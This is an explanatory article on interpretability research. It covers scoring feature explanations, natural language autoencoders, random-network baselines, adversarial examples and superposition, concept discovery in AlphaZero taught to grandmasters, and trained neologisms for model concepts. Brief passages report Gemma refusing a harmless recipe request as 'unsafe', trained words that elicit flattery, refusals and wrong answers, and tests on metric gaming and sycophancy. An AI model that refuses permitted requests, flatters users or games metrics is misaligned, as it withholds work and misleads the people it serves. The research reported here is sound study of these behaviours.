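An effect test can measure how graded a feature's effect is by removing the feature on inputs that activate it weakly, moderately and strongly. Removal changes the model's internal state in proportion to the feature's activation, but later layers may not respond in proportion. If they respond the same way to all activations above some level, the model is using a graded feature as a yes-or-no signal.

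### Predicting activations from a description

Reconstruction tests do use words, but they score a description by how much of the model's internal activity one can recover from it. The simplest kind is OpenAI's simulation score, the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the description. Feldhus and Kopf caution that a high correlation may come more from the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns than from the description.

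A high correlation also doesn't show that the description captures gradations. Suppose the activations on six inputs are 0, 0, 0, 6, 8 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 0, 0, 10, 8 and 6. The correlation is 0.85, although the predictions put the three active inputs in reverse order and the correlation among those three is −1. To test gradedness, an evaluator should sample inputs evenly from several activation levels and report the correlation among the active ones separately.

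### Rebuilding the whole state

Newer methods describe a model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns the internal state h into a short English text. The other sees only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the state. The score is

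1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average state. A pair that always produces the average state scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The pairs at Anthropic started at about 0.3 to 0.4, after practice on summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a different chance level, the average cosine similarity between rebuilt states and states from other texts. If that average is 0.8 and the average similarity with the correct states is 0.9, the score is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, much lower than the raw similarity of 0.9.

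Nobody judges whether a concept applies, so disagreement about borderline cases can't affect either score. But the scores don't require the English to have its usual meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder, which only has to distinguish one state from another. Two models trained together could in principle come to use "rabbit" for something unrelated to rabbits and still score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising drift in the wording.

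The researchers also tested a description by its effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its state suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt the state from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's real state. When they added enough of the difference, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the words corresponded to something the model used, at least in this case.

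Other statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Naming him might even raise the score by helping the second model identify the right part of history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore changes one claim at a time, measures how much worse the reconstruction gets, and checks whether the claim is true.

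It is hard to check whether a claim is true when it is about the model's state rather than the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description implausible instead of false if it says a baking recipe is about dogs, because the model might conceivably be representing dogs while it reads the recipe.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They think part of the problem is that the second model has to produce a single state, although a description usually fits many. Suppose one description fits states that are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another fits states that are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be −2 or 2.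 The best single estimate for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the two descriptions get the same score. Their method, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of states compatible with it. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

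## How can a concept that humans lack be told from noise?

Some features score badly with every explanation anyone proposes, and people who look at their strongest inputs can't see what these have in common. In Cammarata's audits, 2–4% of neuron poles were still not understood. There are four possible reasons:

- The feature tracks a real distinction that people lack. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that are invisible to us. A model could likewise use a distinction for which we have neither a word nor an idea, which would make it a *machine-only concept*.
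- The feature mixes familiar concepts. One that responds to dogs, invoices and the colour red looks mysterious until someone separates the three.
- The tool is at fault. An SAE, for example, may produce features that the model itself doesn't use.
- The apparent pattern is noise, a coincidence in the inputs that researchers happened to examine.

Asking people what a feature means can't distinguish a concept that humans lack from noise. Four other checks don't depend on human concepts: comparing the network with untrained copies, looking for the same feature in separately trained models, measuring the feature's effect on the output, and using it to predict something in new data.

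### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of places tested, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise will produce about 500 apparent discoveries.

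*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps (which mark the pixels that matter to an answer), probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal state), SAEs and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some of these false discoveries. Others survive because the effect is larger than chance, though no larger than in a random network.

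The paper therefore proposes using random networks as the baseline. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and 0.31 if 30 do.

One experiment used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's internal states. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. A randomised network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can use "wonderful" as a sign of a good review even if the network has learned nothing. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did significantly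 better than those on the randomised copies.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAE features. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them, then had another language model explain the features and take the fuzzing test. Features from the trained and randomised models often got similar scores, especially at larger sizes. But when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

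So the features of the randomised models were not noise. They responded consistently to something in the text, usually one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if all of it falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. The features of randomised models did not become more complex in this way.

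A feature that also appears in untrained copies of the model may follow a real pattern in the inputs, but training didn't create it. A feature that appears only after training is a better candidate for a concept that humans lack, though it could still be a mixture.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and argues that every explanation is a statistical estimate. Researchers should say what it estimates, how uncertain it is and which alternatives they have ruled out. To do so they have to specify a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

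L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q).

For a single feature, each question could be how active the feature is on a given input, and the permitted explanations could be a thousand English nouns. The error of the best-fitting noun then measures how badly the whole list fits the feature. According to the paper, restricting the explanations to a short list is an assumption, not a finding.

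Several explanations may also have the same error. If every horse in the test images has a rider, "horse" and "rider" will predict a feature's activations equally well, and adding more such images won't help. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*. The paper describes this as more serious than a missing correction for multiple comparisons, and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. Researchers can then look for cases where the explanations predict different activations, such as a horse in an empty field.

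These requirements apply to testing claims. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is where a search for machine-only concepts would have to start.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks use real patterns invisible to people comes from research on *adversarial examples*. These are images that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers regarded them as flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation with a training trick:

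1. Train an ordinary image classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
3. Adjust the pixels very slightly until the classifier answers "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Label the adjusted image "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these images, most of which look mislabelled to people.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

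If the adjustments were meaningless, the new network should have done little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 63.3% of images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained normally.

The adjustments might have made the dogs very slightly more cat-like in ways that people could in principle see. A stricter version of the experiment rules this out by giving every image in a class the same new label, so that every dog, for example, becomes a "cat". A network that relies on visible features will then call new dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so the network must have learned invisible patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the right class.

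Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust. With two classes, let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if

average of min_δ y·f(x + δ) > 0,

where δ is any change small enough to be allowed. Suppose the average is 0.8 for a feature that detects floppy ears and 0.5 for one that detects a fine texture. If the worst allowed change lowers the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, the averages become 0.7 and −0.4. Both features help with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can turn the texture against the classifier.

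The objection that the new network absorbed its knowledge from the first classifier, which had seen correct labels, is partly right. But only the tiny pixel changes could carry that knowledge, and it worked on unaltered photographs.

### Real properties or artefacts?

Patterns that predict new data aren't pure noise, but they could still be artefacts, which are regular effects of how an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch although the horn doesn't change. A listener who knows nothing about sound waves will wrongly conclude that the horn changed, while one who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a pattern that humans can't see could help a network identify cats but reveal more about how networks process images than about cats.

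Philosophers of science have asked how to tell whether the patterns people can't perceive are concepts or noise, and the question has no quick answer. It helps to find out what produces a pattern, or to see whether very different methods also find it. This is better than calling every such pattern an artefact, which would rule out machine-only concepts by definition.

There is some evidence that patterns invisible to humans recur across networks. Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial examples with one network, ResNet-50, and trained five kinds of network on them using the stricter relabelling. The better a kind of network learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that kind, as one would expect if they share such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran, however, constructed adversarial changes that did not transfer between networks,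 and networks trained on them did not become good classifiers. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network.

However, all of these networks learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used three training methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They made one set of images that kept mainly the visible patterns and another that kept mainly the invisible ones. For each training method, they divided the accuracy with each set by the accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for visible patterns and 0.307 for invisible ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

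This suggests that the patterns are less widely useful than visible features such as ears, but it doesn't show that they are noise. If accuracy on ordinary images is 80%, a ratio of 0.307 means about 25%, which is still well above guessing. The researchers also extracted the patterns from classifiers trained on labels, so other methods may rely on different invisible patterns. A real property can also be useless for most purposes. For example, seeing the extra colours in plumage doesn't help a bird find uniformly brown seeds.

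### Mixtures of familiar features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the invisible patterns are combinations of ordinary features. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If an attacker raises feature i by δ_i, and its direction overlaps with the "cat" direction by ε_i, the apparent activation of "cat" rises by

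Σ δ_i ε_i.

If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to "cat". No single change is noticeable, and the combination looks like noise to people. A new network could still learn from the combination because it is made of useful features.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent up to 100 features with 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they had no way to change superposition directly and watch the effect, so they found only indirect evidence. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as expected if these versions have less superposition.

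Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that training against attacks removed exactly the weak ones. But the strong features were 30 times as large, so we can infer little from this result about which patterns in photographs are invisible or why. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to several causes, none of which explains every case.

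Researchers can test more directly whether a mysterious feature in a language model is a mixture of familiar concepts. They can use half of the inputs to find the weighted sum of familiar concepts that best predicts the feature's activations, then check how well this sum predicts them on the other half. If it predicts nearly everything, the feature is a mixture. If a large part remains unexplained and recurs in other models, that part may be something new. The result depends on which familiar concepts the researchers include. Some combinations also deserve to count as concepts in their own right, such as "uncle", which combines "brother" and "parent".

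### Does the model use the feature?

If removing a feature changes the model's output, the feature isn't just an artifact of the tool that found it, but it may still not track anything in the world. Nakkiran's adversarial changes altered the classifier's answer even though they contained nothing another network could learn from.

Even if removing a feature doesn't change a network's output, the feature isn't necessarily noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which other parts of a network compensated for the part that researchers removed. In such cases, researchers may need to remove several parts together before the output changes.

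It is also easy to dismiss a feature as an artefact of the tool too soon. SAE features are supposed to be active rarely, but some are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of all tokens. It was unclear whether these dense features were artefacts until *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argued that they reflect real computations. Some track a token's position in the text, which anyone can verify by counting.

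The table gives rough expectations for the four possibilities.

| | Absent from untrained copies? | Recurs in separately trained models? | Affects the output? | Predicts new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distinction | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Mixture | Usually | Its parts do | Usually | No better than its parts |
| Fault of the tool | Not always | Only with similar tools | Little | Sometimes |
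| Noise | No | No | Sometimes | No |

### Unlabelled features in models of biology

Models trained on biological data suit these checks well because researchers can compare an unnamed feature with laboratory measurements. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells and found that 41–55% of their SAE features matched no entry in databases of known biology.

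Between 95% and 98.5% of these unlabelled features were active together with labelled ones, but this is weak evidence that they represent related biology. Just 6 to 12 large groups contained 96–99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would have had labelled neighbours. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that nobody had tested the unlabelled features by experimentally disturbing the cells.

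A more successful case concerns Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) analyses Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments.

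This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. To test the idea without the large model, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in total. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some were bound to fit by chance, as in the salmon's brain. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the 11 measures selected at least 90 times.

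They then tested a simple model using these 11 measures on 25 people from a separate study. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measures used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
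| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The final model scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it wasn't simply detecting any brain disease. The interval for fragment length excludes the score expected from guessing, but it overlaps widely with the other two intervals, and 25 people are too few to establish that length works better than methylation. Goodfire also cautions that length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

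An untrained copy of Pleiades would be a useful comparison. The model reads DNA roughly letter by letter, so a longer fragment is a longer input, and even a random network might pass that information on. If it did, the link to Alzheimer's would still be interesting, but the features would not have needed training to track length. People also already had the concept of fragment length, which cancer researchers were using. The analysis added a reason to measure it in another disease.

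A feature of Evo 2, another DNA model, has been tested more broadly. Evo 2 learned from DNA without labels, and its developers found an SAE feature, number 19746, that was active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The benchmark *LAMBDA* tested the feature on a separate set of genomes. In some, it was active almost exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It averaged 0.636 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used Evo 2 to find prophages. The feature tracks something biologists can locate in a genome, but "prophage" describes it much better in some bacteria than in others.

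## Can people learn a concept that only the machine has?

Biologists knew about fragment length and prophages before anyone found features for them in DNA models. If a model uses a distinction that nobody has thought of, people can't compare it with a concept of their own, but they might be able to learn it.

### Human and machine concepts as two sets

In a 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim called for a language that would help people learn from AI. Kim represented the concepts that people have as one set, H, and those that machines have as another, M. The sets overlap, but some concepts belong only to people (H − M) and some only to machines (M − H).

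The usual example of M − H comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move. There may be no such idea, since a program can also beat people by calculating further ahead. One move isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

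There is better evidence that human and machine concepts overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the internal state of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

Picturing human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets is too simple, because it treats every concept as either shared or not. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection. But people's concepts of "finch" also differ from one another, so a machine's concept must differ from people's by more than theirs differ from each other to count as machine-only.

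### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for machine-only concepts in chess, where centuries of play provide a record of what people know. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

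Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal state. They had no labelled examples of unknown concepts, so they compared continuations instead. From any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let z⁺_t be the internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻_t the state after t moves of an inferior one. The researchers then solve

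minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. The problem is *convex*, so any solution that is at least as good as all nearby ones is also the best overall. If AlphaZero chooses a line because that line avoids something, the inequality is reversed. A direction of all zeros would satisfy these conditions, so the method also needs a minimum gap between the two sides of each inequality.

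Suppose the internal state has three numbers and the gap must be at least 1. In one comparison, the preferred line's state minus the inferior line's is (2, 0, −3). The smallest v that works is (0, 0, −0.33), since −0.33 × −3 is about 1. In a second comparison, the difference is (2, 1, 1), and this v gives a gap of −0.33, which is too small. The smallest v that works for both is (0.5, 0, 0). Each comparison rules out directions that fitted the earlier ones by accident, so the researchers used several inferior lines that branched off at different points.

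The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. To decide which layers to examine, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions its internal states covered. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from grandmasters' games covered 7,857. Layer 23 showed a similar difference, but the two layers they checked in between showed almost none.

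Many of the directions they found represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of these:

- **Teachability.** The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
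- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct v from the main directions in human games, and again from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter shows only that the patterns in AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than the patterns in human games do, so someone may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new chess concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing a piece for long-term advantage.

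### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

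| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. After this exchange, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't.

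A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by placing one's own pieces better. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

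### What did the grandmasters learn?

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is too small. By the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation. However, if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

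Even if the improvement is real, it may have come from learning that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong, rather than from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual moves. The test on the student network could detect such general learning because another student studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the test on people had no such comparison. A grandmaster who studied equally surprising puzzles unrelated to the concept might have improved just as much.

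*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study with a stricter design. People learned about electrical circuits on their own, with explanations from a language-model pipeline, or with short explanations by experts. They then took tests in two related subjects. The machine's explanations were not yet enough to teach people the intended strategy, choosing the most informative examples to learn from. The title refers to a distinction between three kinds of machine learning. A weak learner only improves its own predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an *ultra-strong* one makes people perform better than they could by studying the examples alone. The grandmasters' results can't show ultra-strong learning, because no player studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's continuations.

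*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test is whether people can use what they have learned to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The grandmasters solved new puzzles, but every test puzzle was an example of a concept they had studied, so a player who tried the same idea on every puzzle could have scored well. The results therefore don't show whether the grandmasters could tell where a concept doesn't apply.

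Schut and colleagues taught players using *prototypes*, their word for any positions that satisfy the inequalities for v. Psychologists use the word for a summary of a category's central tendency. Still, some of these positions could be better examples of a concept than others. If v·z⁺ exceeds v·z⁻ by 5 in one position and by 0.1 in another, the first is a much clearer example, and a small change to v could make the second fail the inequality. A new concept could therefore have typical and borderline members, as "furniture" does. Researchers could test this by checking whether players find AlphaZero's move more often when the gap is wide, and whether they rate those positions as better examples.

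Researchers could also check whether people who learn from the same examples acquire the same concept. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster different concepts to test more of them, so their study can't show this. Two players might both improve on a concept and still disagree about whether it applies to a new position, as people disagree about whether hiking is a sport.

### New words for machine concepts

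Chess players are used to learning from puzzles, but in other fields people may need a way to talk about what they are learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for *neologisms*, newly coined words that refer either to a machine's concept or to a human one that people want a machine to follow. They give three main reasons:

- People and machines divide up the world differently, and a short name makes it easier to discuss a concept that nobody fully understands yet.
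- Useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything.
- A familiar name encourages people to overlook differences. Researchers called one neuron a "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive. The new name "sentiment_M" would remind them that the machine's version may differ from sentiment as people understand it.

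Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word. Each training example pairs a prompt that contains the new word with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write out one version of the training objective. Let r be the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. If r_c is the value for the preferred answer and r_r the value for the rejected one, training minimises

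−log σ(β(r_c − r_r)) − log σ(β r_c),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.2. The first term rewards a larger difference between the two answers, and the second rewards making the preferred answer more likely. Both values of r start at 0, which gives a loss of 1.39. If training moves r_c to 5 and r_r to −5, the loss falls to 0.44. In their model, the embedding had 4,096 numbers to train.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried three new words on Gemma, a language model from Google. The first stood for a human instruction about length. When they asked Gemma to "ensure" that its answers to their test prompts had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, none of the answers had the right length. Many more did after they replaced "ensure" with the new word.

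The second word stood for diversity. When Gemma was prompted to guess a number from 1 to 9, its guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Only the third word, "good_M", was meant for teaching people about a machine's concept. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and the researchers trained the word's embedding on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma rated its answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to the second kind 3.2. This suggests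 that Gemma rates refusals badly, which is a modest discovery. However, the ordinary word "good" might have produced much the same answers, and the researchers didn't test whether people could learn to predict Gemma's ratings.

### Can a model explain its new word?

A new word is more useful to people if they can find out what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts, such as short answers and flattery, in a small version of Gemma 3. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and had it answer twelve open-ended questions about the word. A second model condensed these answers into a description.

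To check these explanations, they put each one into a prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the answers moved towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the explanation − original score) / (training score − original score).

One word meant "answer in a single sentence". Without it, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers averaged 1.2. Gemma suggested "lack" as one of the word's synonyms, which seemed unrelated. But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. "Lack" also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

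Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. People understand brevity but don't use "lack" as a word for it, so "lack" is not a machine-only concept. The example also shows that the researchers' test measures whether an explanation works on a model, not whether a person would understand it, since someone who read that the new word meant "lack" would probably not expect short answers.

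### Would a long description do?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for coining words even though existing ones may be able to describe anything, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

The follow-up study is a partial test because it compares each new word with the long description and with the best single-word synonym. The figures are the share of the gap that each closed.

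| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words did better than the descriptions on average, but only because of one concept, "frequent use of 'like'". Without it, the words average 90% and the descriptions 92%. The instruction "use the word 'like' a lot" describes that concept easily, but the generated description apparently missed it. Park and colleagues also compared trained words with the instructions that had produced the words' training examples. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instructions 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the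 word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%.

All these concepts began as instructions in English, so unsurprisingly English can express them. A fairer test needs a concept that is hard to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closer with a new word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Prompts with the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The researchers did not compare the word with a long description.

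That concept is easy to define in English, but the definition doesn't tell anyone what such answers look like. Similarly, "the direction v has a higher value on the preferred line" defines one of AlphaZero's concepts exactly but would be useless to a grandmaster. So words can pick out any concept, as the objection says, without conveying it to the reader. Examples may convey a concept better than a definition or a new name.

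A familiar word can help a model more than a description. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three examples of a logical operation and asked them to continue. For XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, adding the name improved accuracy more than adding a description. For XNOR, which outputs 1 when they match, neither the name nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent books, so models have probably seen many more uses of it. This suggests that a word helps because the model has experience with it, rather than because the word exists. A person who hears a new word for a machine's concept would not have that experience yet.

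The evidence that new words combine well is mixed. Berthon and colleagues successfully combined words they had trained separately. But when Park and colleagues used their two words together, the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23% of the gap. Some traits are also hard to attach to a word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used trained words to keep unwanted behaviour out of a model's normal answers. This worked for gaming a metric but not for sycophancy or harassment.

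These words can also be graded. When Park and colleagues used their new word to ask for answers that were "not" child-friendly and then "anti" child-friendly, the answers became progressively more technical. A person learning such a word would therefore need to see examples of different strengths, not just the best ones.

### Will the gap close by itself?

Others expect the difference between human and machine concepts to disappear as models improve. The overlap has clearly grown, since language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and programs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models still react to changes that mean nothing to people, as with adversarial examples, and that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap.

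Both sides could be right, because there are two gaps. A model that learns every human concept eliminates H − M, but it may also learn concepts that people don't have, which makes M − H larger. Finding human concepts in AlphaZero is evidence about the overlap, but it doesn't show how much lies outside it.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the later layers discard information that isn't used to choose a move. To test whether the gap grows with ability, researchers would have to compare networks of different strengths, not layers of the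 same network.

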